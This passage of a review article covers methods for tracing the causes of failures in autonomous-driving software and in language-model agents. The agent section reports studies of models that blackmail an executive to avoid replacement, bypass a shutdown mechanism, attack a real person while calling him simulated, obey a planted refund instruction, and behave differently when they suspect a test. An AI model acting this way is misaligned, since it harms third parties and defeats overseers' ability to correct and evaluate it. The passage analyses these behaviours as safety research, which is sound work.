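The procedure assumes that only one component is at fault, but more than one can be. In an invented example, a pedestrian becomes visible 40 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. Perception takes 1.5 seconds to report him, by which time the car has covered 22.5 m and has 17.5 m left. The planner brakes at 5 m/s², so the car needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 m to stop and hits him.

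With perfect perception, the car would have the full 40 m and would stop in time. It would also stop if perception stayed slow but the planner braked at 8 m/s², because stopping would then take about 14 m. Wan and colleagues' procedure finds only the first solution. The car stops when every component except planning is perfect, so step 1 rules out planning and step 2 returns perception. Because step 1 replaces the real perception module with a perfect one, it doesn't reveal that the planner brakes too gently for the real one.

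Which module should change depends on the specification, so more simulation can't determine it. If the specification allows perception 1.5 seconds to respond, the planner should brake harder, but if it requires a response within half a second, perception is at fault. A tester could account for this by replacing a module with a substitute that performs only as well as the specification requires.

The procedure may also return no component. Suppose perception misses the pedestrian, and the control module would have failed to brake even if perception had detected him. Correcting both prevents the crash, so step 1 rules out planning, but correcting only one does not prevent it. The failure is overdetermined within the software, and the tester can handle this by correcting components in groups. Four replaceable components have 16 combinations, which take about half an hour to test at two minutes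 per run, though a flaky test would need many more runs.

Wan and colleagues consider two independent faults very unlikely. They cite a company whose cars drove up to 18,000 miles between human interventions, and infer that the chance of one fault causing a violation in a given mile is below 1/18,000 and the chance of two is close to 1/18,000². This calculation assumes the faults are unrelated, but automated testing searches for difficult scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing at night in heavy rain, that can be hard for several components at once.

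Step 1 can also wrongly attribute a crash to planning when no plan could have prevented it. If a pedestrian steps out two metres in front of a fast car, the car will hit them even with perfect perception, prediction, localisation and control, so Step 1 will attribute the crash to planning.

### Changing the surroundings, then the settings

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) looks for a software setting that contributed to the accident. It first searches for a small change to the surroundings that prevents the accident, which gives it a passing run similar to the failing one. It then compares the messages in the two runs, measuring how far two messages differ by the share of their fields that don't match. The suspect is the module whose messages first diverge sharply, shortly before the car's behaviour changes.

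Finally, ROCAS restores the original surroundings and searches for a small change to that module's settings that would prevent the accident. The car's earlier path must stay nearly the same, because otherwise the search could succeed by keeping the car parked. The table shows four of the accident types.

| Accident | Change to the surroundings | Module | Change to the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car treats a slow vehicle as stationary and hits it | Vehicle's speed from 0.98 to 1.2 m/s | Prediction | Speed limit for "stationary" from 0.99 to 0.50 m/s |
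| The car stops although it could pass between two stopped vehicles | One vehicle moved 5 cm | Planning | Side clearance from 0.60 to 0.20 m |
| The car stops in a roundabout because of a red truck | Truck removed | Perception | Braking threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 |
| The car stops for the wrong traffic light | Light changed from red to green | Perception | Braking threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 |

In the first accident, both changes point to the same cause. The other vehicle's speed was just below the limit under which the software treats an object as stationary, so either a slightly faster vehicle or a lower limit prevents the crash. In the second, ROCAS identified the same setting that Wan and colleagues found was making the car stop for obstacles outside its lane.

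The fourth result is less convincing. The software brakes when a neural network's estimate of the probability that it should brake exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.90 prevents the unnecessary stop, but it may also prevent the car from braking at real red lights. Feng and colleagues tested the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs and found higher success rates than with the old ones. Variations on an unnecessary stop don't show how the car behaves when it needs to stop. The experiment shows that the setting affects the accident, but the fault may be in the network that recognised the wrong light.

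Comparing messages can also make perception look faulty when it isn't. ROCAS identified perception as the suspect component in all three accident types where the change removed an object or switched a traffic light. But perception's output should change when a truck disappears or a light turns green, so a difference there doesn't indicate a fault. Changes that only slightly shift position or speed avoid most of this problem.

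The evaluation covered 144 accidents of 12 types, on Apollo and the research system LAV. ROCAS found a responsible setting for ten types, which include 137 of the accidents. In the other two types, the software lacked a necessary function, such as a way to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side, so there was no setting to correct. Three types account for 116 of the 144 accidents, so there is little evidence for the others. Narrowing the search to one module was essential, because Apollo has 1,114 settings, 222 of them in planning, and a search through all modules found nothing within 12 hours.

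### From the module to the code

Newer work tries to use the system's division into modules more directly. *MoDitector* (2025) starts from a chosen module and searches for failures that it triggers. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, which uses language-model agents to find the faulty module and then the faulty code.

In one example, Apollo fails to overtake a nearly stationary car although it has enough room. The failure appears in the planned path, but it arose because the prediction module wrongly predicted that the other car would get in the way. Knowing that the prediction module was at fault still leaves more than 29,000 lines of code to search. The bug was in a filter that discarded likely paths for nearby vehicles.

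To find the faulty module, HINT converts the recording into a timeline and a map view, which a language model uses to describe the scene. An agent then proposes possible faults and runs scripts to test them. It checks whether a module's output follows from its inputs, fits what later modules did, and makes sense on the map. To find the fault in the code, one agent reads only the design documents and describes what each step should do, while another reads only the code and describes what it does. HINT ranks functions by how much the two descriptions differ and how reliable the evidence is.

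The evaluation used 63 deliberate faults and nine real bugs, and HINT identified the right module for eight of the real bugs. The table compares HINT's code search with that of Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that used the same language model. Both tools received the correct module in advance. Each figure is the share of bugs for which the faulty code was among the tool's top suggestions.

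| Faulty code among the top suggestions | HINT, deliberate | Claude Code, deliberate | HINT, real | Claude Code, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right class, first suggestion | 46.0% | 57.2% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| Right class, top five | 74.6% | 66.7% | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| Right function, top ten | 90.5% | 73.0% | 88.9% | 33.3% |

HINT has a clear lead on the real bugs, but there are only nine, so each one changes the result by 11 percentage points. The bugs come from public code changes, which may have been in the language model's training data. That could have helped both tools, so the absolute figures are more doubtful than the comparison. Given only the recording, HINT had the right class among its top five suggestions for seven of the nine bugs.

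HINT's answer is a language model's judgement of the evidence, made without rerunning the scenario. An engineer can test that answer by replacing the suspected function with a correct version and rerunning the scenario. Zheng and colleagues used a similar comparison to build their benchmark, keeping a case only if the current version of Apollo passed and the version with the fault failed.

### Systems without accessible components

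All these methods need access to the system's internals. CPSDebug, ACAV and ROCAS must record internal signals or messages, and HINT also needs source code and design documents. To use idealised substitutes, engineers must be able to replace messages during a run. A company that buys a sealed perception unit may be able to replace its output but not find the cause of an error inside it. Engineers can sometimes create the access themselves. LAV doesn't use the kind of messaging system that ROCAS expects, so Feng and colleagues separated its modules by hand, which took about two hours.

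An end-to-end driving model isn't divided into separate modules in this way, because it consists entirely of machine-learning models that turn sensor data into driving commands. Shaw and colleagues left these models out of their review, partly because debugging them is largely the same as analysing any other neural network. Feng and colleagues state that, for an end-to-end model, ROCAS can identify only the object that triggered the accident. Methods that change the scenario still work, and so do heatmaps if the network's internals are available, but neither can trace the failure to a particular module.

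Some of the same reasoning may apply if the network also outputs a list of the objects it has detected. An engineer can compare that list with the simulator's, and a missing pedestrian would suggest a perception problem. She could test this by correcting the list and rerunning the scenario, but the test works only if the part of the network that chooses the steering and braking uses the list. If that part uses earlier layers instead, correcting the list will have no effect, whether or not the missed detection caused the crash.

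## Can the causes of a language-model agent's failures be found in the same way?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, calls a software tool to carry it out, reads the result and repeats these steps until the task ends. Its failures include wrong answers and harmful actions that nobody asked for, such as threatening an employee. A scenario consists of a prompt, a set of tools and an environment, which is often simulated. The elements that can be removed from it are sentences and circumstances, such as a line in the instructions or an email in the inbox.

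A tester can change one of these and run the agent again, as with obstacles on a track. But a language model normally draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so almost every test is flaky and the tester has to compare failure rates. The oracle is often another language model that classifies the run, which adds more errors.

### Generating the failing scenarios

Automated auditing tools look for failures in language models, as search algorithms do in driving software, and they too return failures without their causes. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, an automated agent converses with the model under test, simulates the users and tools, and scores the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make the test harder for models to recognise. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026)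 reports that an independent non-profit took over Petri in May 2026, when version 3.0 came out. A second tool, Bloom, starts from a description of one behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) used Bloom to analyse such descriptions and generate varied scenarios from them.

### Changing a circumstance and counting the failures

In a 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment, Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a version of the study's blackmail scenario, in which the model plays an assistant called Alex. The emails reveal that Kyle, the new technology chief, will wipe Alex at 5 pm and install a replacement, and that Kyle is having an affair. In the worst outcome, the model threatens to expose the affair.

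Two circumstances might explain the blackmail. Kyle's plans conflict with the approach Alex has followed so far, and a new system is about to replace Alex. Anthropic's researchers removed the goal conflict by giving the model no explicit goal and stating that the replacement had the same priorities. Most of the models they tested still resorted to blackmail, so the conflict was not necessary for the blackmail to occur.

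The threat of replacement may be enough to cause the failure on its own, but the conflict may still have contributed, like obstacle A on the four-obstacle track. Finding out requires runs with only the conflict and runs with neither the conflict nor the threat. Some models also wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement's priorities, so for them the conflict may have remained despite the change.

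An agent's behavior can depend heavily on a few sentences in its instructions, as a dispute about shutdown illustrates. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that several models sometimes bypass a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explain this better than self-preservation does, according to BlueDot's introduction to a replication project.

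In the DeepMind version of the test, the model requests maths problems one at a time. The third problem comes with a notice that the next request will shut the machine down, which would stop the model from submitting its answers. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition and counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
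|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown notice comes | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task | 100% |

The strict definition makes the first two rates look worse than they are, because it counted a model as non-compliant if it first tried to save its answers. When given the clear priority rule, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of the roughly 500 runs. Palisade clarified its instructions too, but some resistance remained. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their environment, it worked less well than their own wording, so the wording explains at least part of the disagreement.

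The last condition is the most informative because it removes the conflict instead of telling the model how to resolve it. A model that resisted shutdown to preserve itself should still resist after finishing its task, and Gemini did not. The model may still have been unsure which instruction took priority, or it may have reasoned that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing and resisted for that reason. Both explanations predict that the model will comply fully once the task is over and that a clear order can override the behaviour. Critics of the DeepMind analysis consider the second explanation more worrying because the same reasoning applies to almost any task, and an order about shutdown doesn't cover other obstacles to finishing it.

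More recently, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false belief led Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to try to attack a real person. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, the model targeted the maintainer of a public software project, who had no connection to the test. Its reasoning described the maintainer as simulated.

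Long agent runs produce more text than a model can handle, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step of the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had no part in the test. They let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it about the same situation.

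With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

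The false belief may still have played a part, because the additions changed the model's answers to questions but may not have changed its reasoning during the task as much. In some runs, Mythos 5 continued to describe the maintainer as simulated despite explicit statements to the contrary. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that it reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it carry on. They note that all the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. They regard their evidence about the underlying cause as indirect, because they had no access to details of the model's training.

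### Which sentences of the reasoning matter?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In the blackmail scenario it may include a sentence such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which looks like a confession of motive. Macar and colleagues tested whether such sentences affect the outcome:

1. Take a run that ended in blackmail and cut its reasoning just before sentence i.
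2. Let the model write the rest 100 times, including the final action.
3. Select the continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original, and compare their final actions with those that follow the original sentence.

The importance of sentence Sᵢ is

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A | different sentence) ‖ p(A | Sᵢ) ]

where A is the type of final action, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

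A model may express the removed idea again a few sentences later, which hides the idea's effect. The researchers therefore resample until the idea stays out of the reasoning. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of interventions this takes. They then recompute the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

The researchers studied 20 blackmail runs from each of four models. Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points in the blackmail rate if there were two possible outcomes and the model blackmailed in half its runs. Sentences that formulate a plan, such as emailing Kyle about the affair, mattered more. The simpler measure, which doesn't account for repeated ideas, had not revealed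 this difference.

The result covers only sentences about survival and not the threat itself, because the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt throughout. A circumstance can influence the reasoning without the model ever mentioning it. Macar and colleagues demonstrate this with multiple-choice questions that come with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion. They picked 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint, and gave the opening sentences of each to a model that had not seen the hint. The more sentences they transferred, the more often this model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The threat of replacement could work the same way, through many small choices. Testing that requires removing the threat itself from the scenario.

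### Finding the decisive step in a record

Resampling a single chain of thought can take thousands of runs. It takes less computation to have a language model read the record of a failed run and name the mistake, much as HINT does for driving software. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called Who&When. It covers systems in which several agents take turns working on a task. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which is the but-for test with a rule for choosing among several causes.

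Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failures. The work took them 84 hours, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. They resolved doubtful cases through discussion, not by correcting the step and rerunning the system.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o read the records. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it saw the whole record at once, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was best at finding the right step when it read the record one step at a time, but it was still right in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for guessing. These figures are averages over two types of system, and over runs with and without access to the task's correct answer. In the longest records, which had 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step.

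Results have improved considerably since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects before choosing the decisive one. The researchers also tested DeFA on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), that benchmark contains 12,326 failures, each created by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. All the methods in the table used the same language model, GLM-5.2.

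| Method | Who&When, agent | Who&When, step | Pro, agent | Pro, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record in one prompt | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Best of seven earlier methods | 63.6% | 43.5% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

On the original benchmark, a newer model with the simple prompt still rarely finds the exact step, so most of the progress there comes from the method. The same prompt does far better on Who&When Pro. The errors inserted in Who&When Pro may be easier to notice because they don't follow from what the agent was doing, or the experts' labels on the original benchmark may be less reliable. The figures don't show which explanation is correct.

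Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report step accuracies 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points above the previous best on the two parts of Who&When. They also consider whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure, but they have a language model judge this without a rerun.

### Rerunning from the disputed step

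*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) shows how a record can mislead. A customer-support agent reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund, decides to obey, issues the refund and confirms it. The mistake is the decision to obey, although the refund that carries it out looks like the mistake. The paper tests for causes by changing a step and checking whether the outcome changes, but this isn't always possible. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns its repairs for programming and arithmetic tasks, but for web browsing it uses a language model to predict the result.

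Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use reruns to score the diagnosis itself. Their agents handle refunds, orders and stock in a simulated shop whose exact state the program can restore. A second model reads the failed run, chooses one step and proposes a replacement action. The original agent then continues from there five times. The score is

(success rate after the replacement) − (success rate after the original action)

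The second term is a placebo that removes the successes the agent would have had just by trying again. Such successes are common, since replaying the original action at a random step led to success in 27.7% of continuations.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures that recurred reliably. The best result was 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63, but no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. In one failure, the agent had sent an incomplete email to a customer, and the models proposed different repairs:

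| Replacement | Success after replacement | Success after original action |
|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first two changes seem to repair the run, though five continuations are too few to be sure about the second. A benchmark with a single correct label would count one of them as wrong. The third proposed change is at a step right next to the best one, yet the agent did worse with it than without it. A method that compared only step numbers would have scored it as nearly correct.

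Canale and Soulis also scored the models by how often they chose the step most popular with the other models. The rank correlation between this score and the repair scores was only 0.43. Part of the mismatch may be noise, since the repair scores don't reliably separate the models. Stronger evidence of a mismatch comes from forcing one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to always intervene at the last step, which lowered its repair score from 45.2 to 28.1. But in earlier research they cite, always naming the last step agreed with the labels in 67% to 96% of cases on existing benchmarks.

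A successful repair shows a point where the failure could still have been avoided, which may come well after the first mistake, but it doesn't show why the agent made the mistake. To find that out, the tester has to change the scenario. The simulated shop includes deliberate traps, such as an outdated policy document and an important memo with a harmless title. Running the same task without the outdated policy would show whether the agent failed because of it.

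### When a rewording changes several things at once

It is hard to change only one thing in a text. The DeepMind researchers' clarified instruction gave shutdown priority over the task, but it also told the model to keep requesting problems, because the model sometimes treated stopping altogether as the right way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise in compliance from 84% to 100% may therefore come from correcting this mistake. Testing each sentence separately would show how much.

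An inserted sentence may also have little effect because it doesn't fit the text around it. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into a model's reasoning before it chose blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other runs changed the blackmail rate very little. The researchers then had the model generate many next sentences at the same point and selected those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. So the content of a handwritten sentence may matter even if inserting that sentence has no effect. But the selected sentences may contain more than the intended meaning, such as a specific, milder plan, which would make doubt seem more effective than it is.

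One safeguard is to measure how much the results vary when the wording changes but the information does not. Canale and Soulis did this with the prompt that asks for a diagnosis. GPT-6 Luna scored 37.1 with the original prompt, 33.5 in a repeat test with that prompt, and 30.6 with a reworded one. The difference between the two prompts was not statistically significant. A tester can write several versions of a scenario with the threat of replacement and several without it. If failure rates differ clearly more between the two groups than within them, the threat itself probably matters, not just its wording in one version.

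### When the model takes the scenario for a test

A change to the scenario can also affect whether the model recognises it as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two forms of recognition. If a model thinks its environment is simulated, it may do things it would avoid in reality, which inflates the failure rate. It may behave better than usual, lowering the rate, if it thinks someone is testing its conduct.

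Both occurred in their larger evaluation, which used Petri to run 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 1% or less for three later Anthropic models. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the later models did so far more often. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the later models are safer or just better at recognising the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the final stage in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

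A model's recognition that it may be in a test can distort a comparison between two versions of a scenario. Suppose a model misbehaves in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. It suspects a test in 10% of runs of the original scenario, so it misbehaves in 54% overall. If an added sentence raises suspicion to 50% by making the scenario look artificial, the overall rate falls to 30%, and the tester may conclude that the sentence's content prevented the failure. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge in 33% of non-compliant runs without an advance warning and in 89% of those with one. The second figure comes from a much smaller set of runs, so it doesn't show that the warning made suspicion more common overall.

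The tester can check for this by measuring how often the agent suspects a test in each version, but counting mentions in its reasoning is not enough. Mythos 5's reasoning rarely mentioned a test during the task, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, its answers described a test of its conduct in 45% of cases. That figure may be too high, because the question itself can prompt suspicion.

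Another approach is to find out what makes a model recognise that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took tasks from the institute's real use of a coding assistant and ran them in a test environment. If a model recognises a real task as a test, the environment is probably responsible. If it suspects a test only when the task is invented, the task needs to be more realistic.

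## How can an explanation be checked?

An explanation can be clear and plausible but still wrong, whether it comes from a rule learner, a search or a language model. A tester can check it in four ways:

- Removal: rerun the failing scenario without the named cause.
- Reproduction: generate new scenarios that keep the cause and vary the rest.
- Prediction: use the explanation to predict the outcomes of scenarios that played no part in producing it.
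- Fault seeding: put a known fault into the system and see whether the method finds it.

Removal, reproduction and prediction test a particular explanation, while fault seeding tests the method that produces explanations.

### Removing the named cause

Suppose an explanation attributes a crash to a parked van. If the car passes when the tester removes the van and changes nothing else, the van made a difference in that scenario. Yaacov and colleagues already run this check while searching for necessary explanations, so repeating it is useful only if the test is flaky. The check reveals more about an explanation from a surrogate model or a language model, because the changed scenario may not have been run yet.

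If the car still crashes without the van, the explanation may still be partly right, because something else may have taken the van's place, as C does for A on the four-obstacle track. If the car doesn't crash, the tester still doesn't know how the van contributed. It may have hidden a pedestrian or narrowed the lane. She could replace the van with a low trailer of the same width, which the car's sensors can see over. If the car still crashes, the narrower lane was probably enough to cause it.

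### Keeping the cause and varying the rest

Suppose the explanation is that the car hits a pedestrian because a parked van hides him. The tester generates 50 new scenarios that all contain the van and the pedestrian, with random weather, traffic and speeds. The system fails in 35 of them. The car hits the pedestrian in 20 of those failures, and hits another vehicle or leaves the road in the other 15.

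The reproduction rate is 20/50 = 40%, not 35/50 = 70%, because only 20 of the 35 failures are of the original type. The other 15 may be worth investigating separately, but they aren't evidence for this explanation. With 50 scenarios, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 26% to 54%.

The tester also needs a comparison, such as 50 scenarios without the van but otherwise drawn from the same ranges. If the car hits the pedestrian in four of these, the rate is 8% without the van and 40% with it, which is good evidence that the van matters. If the car hits him in 18, the rate without the van is 36%, and the explanation has little support.

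A rate of 40% also suggests that the explanation leaves something out. If nearly all of the 20 collisions happened at high speed, the tester can add speed to the explanation and test the new version on another set of scenarios. The rate depends on how much she varies the scenarios. Fifty near-copies of the original crash would probably give a rate close to 100%, but that would be little evidence that the explanation is right.

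The new scenarios must contain the cause that the explanation gives, and they may not if a language model writes them. Song and colleagues' survey of generative AI in testing lists reported errors such as wrong road shapes, wrong numbers of lanes and misplaced vehicles. If the explanation is that a van's position causes the failure, and the model puts the van in the wrong place, the system may not fail and the explanation would wrongly appear to be false.

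### Predicting outcomes and seeding faults

Predicting the outcomes of new scenarios suits general rules, such as "the car fails in heavy rain near a parked van". It exposes rules that fit the original runs by luck. However, a rule would still pass if it named something that merely accompanies the cause, such as the fog's colour. The new scenarios should not come from the search that found the original failures, because they would share its biases.

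Of the four checks, only fault seeding lets the tester know the right answer beforehand. But seeded faults may differ from real ones. Zheng and colleagues seeded faults such as inverted conditions, missing safety checks and wrong thresholds, and suggest that these can contain obvious clues. Claude Code's first suggestion was right more often than HINT's on the seeded faults but far less often on the real bugs, so a benchmark of seeded faults can favour the wrong method.

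### Building new scenarios from a language model's explanation

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Bug2Scenario*, apply the reproduction check to explanations written by language models. Their tool starts from a simulated failure, called the seed, and works in four steps:

1. Summarise the scenario, the oracle's verdict and the events just before the failure.
2. Have a language model propose a causal explanation, and turn it into a pattern that lists the actors involved, how they interacted, the visible failure and the conditions that new scenarios must keep.
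3. Have the model suggest variations, such as different weather or another starting position for an actor, and convert these into scenario files with a rule-based program.
4. Run the new scenarios and sort them into invalid, no failure, different failure and same root cause.

In one seed, the car collided with an actor in its path. When a language model received only the label "collision", its new scenario ended in a red-light violation. When it received the pattern, its new scenario ended in the same kind of collision.

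The fuzzer DriveFuzz generated 1,000 runs of the open-source driving system Autoware in the CARLA simulator. Of these, 169 failed, and Cao and colleagues selected 30 of those as seeds. Six language models each wrote two new scenarios per seed, 360 in all. The oracle recorded a failure in 178 of them. In another 19, the vehicle reached its destination safely. Of the rest, 143 left incomplete records without a recorded failure, and 20 broke down in the simulator.

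The same six models also wrote one scenario per seed using only a summary of the scenario and the failure label. The table compares these 180 scenarios with 180 of the scenarios based on explanations.

| Verdict | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same root cause | 65 (36%) | 53 (29%) |
| Partial or borderline | 34 (19%) | 27 (15%) |
| Not preserved | 81 (45%) | 100 (56%) |

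The difference in the first row is not statistically significant (p = 0.104). When the borderline cases are added, the counts are 99 and 80, and the difference is significant (p = 0.011). But the oracle recorded a failure in only 94 of the 180 runs with explanations, so at least five of the 99 had no recorded failure. The test also treats the 180 pairs as independent, although they come from only 30 seeds, so the p-values may be too low.

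### What does "same root cause" mean here?

Two doctoral students in computer science assigned the labels. They compared the video and the available records of each run with the seed's pattern, using scripts to extract the evidence. They labeled a run "same root cause" only if the evidence was unambiguous. The paper doesn't report how often the students agreed.

A larger problem is that the pattern comes from the language model's explanation, which may be wrong. The label therefore shows only that a new run fits that explanation. Two runs can also fit the same pattern because of faults in different modules, so "same interaction" would be a more accurate name for the label.

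The experiment is thus weak evidence of whether the explanations are correct. Models given an explanation produced 12 more matching scenarios out of 180, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a real difference might come from the extra information in the prompt, which included details of the moments before the failure and a list of conditions to keep. Giving the models an explanation from a different seed would test this. If they produced matching scenarios at the same rate, the content of the explanation would not matter.

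The results also vary by type of failure. For seeds with a collision, 8 of 72 scenarios had the same root cause with an explanation and 11 of 72 without one. For seeds with a red-light violation, 43 of 108 did with an explanation and 32 of 108 without one. Red-light violations may be easy to reproduce by accident, since 150 of DriveFuzz's original 1,000 runs contained one. With an explanation, 63% of scenarios had the same root cause when the seed had one type of failure, 25% when it had two and 6% when it had three.

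For nine seeds, none of the six models had produced a scenario with the same root cause. Cao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the records of the failed attempts and let it try again over four more rounds. It succeeded for three of the nine, all within the first two. This took 132 new scenarios in total, so some of the successes may be due to the number of attempts rather than better explanations.

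### Comparing explanations with known repairs

Comparing an explanation with a repair that engineers have already made is a more independent check. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12 past incidents involving the software of Volvo's driverless mining trucks. For each incident, several language-model agents analysed the report and the truck's recording, without seeing the repair, and produced three ranked explanations. Two engineers from the software team then compared these with the repair. They accepted an explanation if it identified the defect well enough for an engineer to make the repair in the right place.

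In 10 of the 12 incidents, one of the top three explanations named a faulty file. One engineer accepted an explanation in nine incidents, and the other in four of those nine. They gave the same score to only 31% of the explanations. So even people who know the repair can disagree about whether an explanation is correct.

Finding the right code was also different from explaining the failure. In three incidents, the agents named the right file or module, but both engineers rejected every explanation because the mechanism was wrong. In another incident, none of the locations they named matched the repair, which covered 17 files, yet both engineers accepted the first explanation.

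One incident shows how a person's theory can mislead a model. A truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The software searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, and the truck had switched off the search by briefly exceeding its limit. The person who reported the incident blamed the speed control because of this excess. A single agent that read the whole report attributed the failure to speed control or braking in all three of its explanations. In the multi-agent system, most agents received the facts without the reporter's theory, and one of them found the real cause.

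Seegers and colleagues also had two language models score the explanations. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted an explanation in five incidents and Claude Sonnet 5 in nine. The more lenient engineer accepted the same nine, but Claude Sonnet 5 had also written the explanations, and models can favour their own output. This is a reason for caution about the scores in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), which uses a language model to compare explanations of driving behaviour with an expert's description.

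Language models may describe a crash well and still get its cause wrong. *CrashSight* (2026) tested eight models on roadside-camera video of real crashes. The models described the scenes well but had difficulty with the order of events and their causes.

A model's stated confidence needs checking too. *CorrectAD* (2025) asks a model whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused a collision, and requests a yes or no with a confidence score. A tester could check the answers about weather by rerunning each scenario in clear conditions. If the scores are reliable, about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right.

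### When the oracle is wrong

An explanation can pass every check even if the case it explains wasn't a failure. When Cao and colleagues reviewed the 169 failures from DriveFuzz, they found that 13 were mislabeled and another 19 were uncertain. Rerunning a mislabeled case with the same oracle would not reveal the mistake, and removing the supposed cause might only stop the false alarm.

Even a precise oracle may measure the wrong thing. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of a pedestrian. The car's centre is 2.1 m from its front bumper and 0.95 m from its side, so at the limit the pedestrian's centre could be 40 cm from the bumper or about 1.5 m from the door. Some runs that broke the rule were not near-collisions. The researchers watched the recordings,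 which is a simple way to find such cases before trying to explain them.

### Do simulated failures happen on real vehicles?

A simulator can show failures that wouldn't happen in reality, or hide failures that would. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first problem a "false alarm" and uses "false confidence" for the belief that a system is safe because the simulator hid its failures. Of the 235 studies it reviews on the gap between simulation and reality, only 61 measured more than one of sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, and those measurements don't establish which differences change a test's verdict.

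Fremont and colleagues tested whether failures found in simulation also occur on a track, using a full-size car running Apollo. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossing the road hesitated and then walked on. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers repeated two unsafe tests and five safe ones on a test track with a dummy pedestrian. Five of the eight runs of the unsafe tests were unsafe on the track, including one collision, and 14 of the 15 runs of the safe tests were safe. Because the unsafe tests were run only eight times, the 95% interval for the share of unsafe runs is wide, from 24% to 91%.

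The same simulated failure also had different apparent causes on the track. The researchers replayed the recordings of the five unsafe runs and attributed one to perception, one to prediction and three to planning. In one run, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run of the same test, it detected him but alternated between yielding and overtaking. These attributions are hypotheses, since nobody reran the tests with the suspected module corrected. If they are right, an explanation such as "the car is unsafe when the pedestrian hesitates" may hold on the track even if an explanation that names a module does not.

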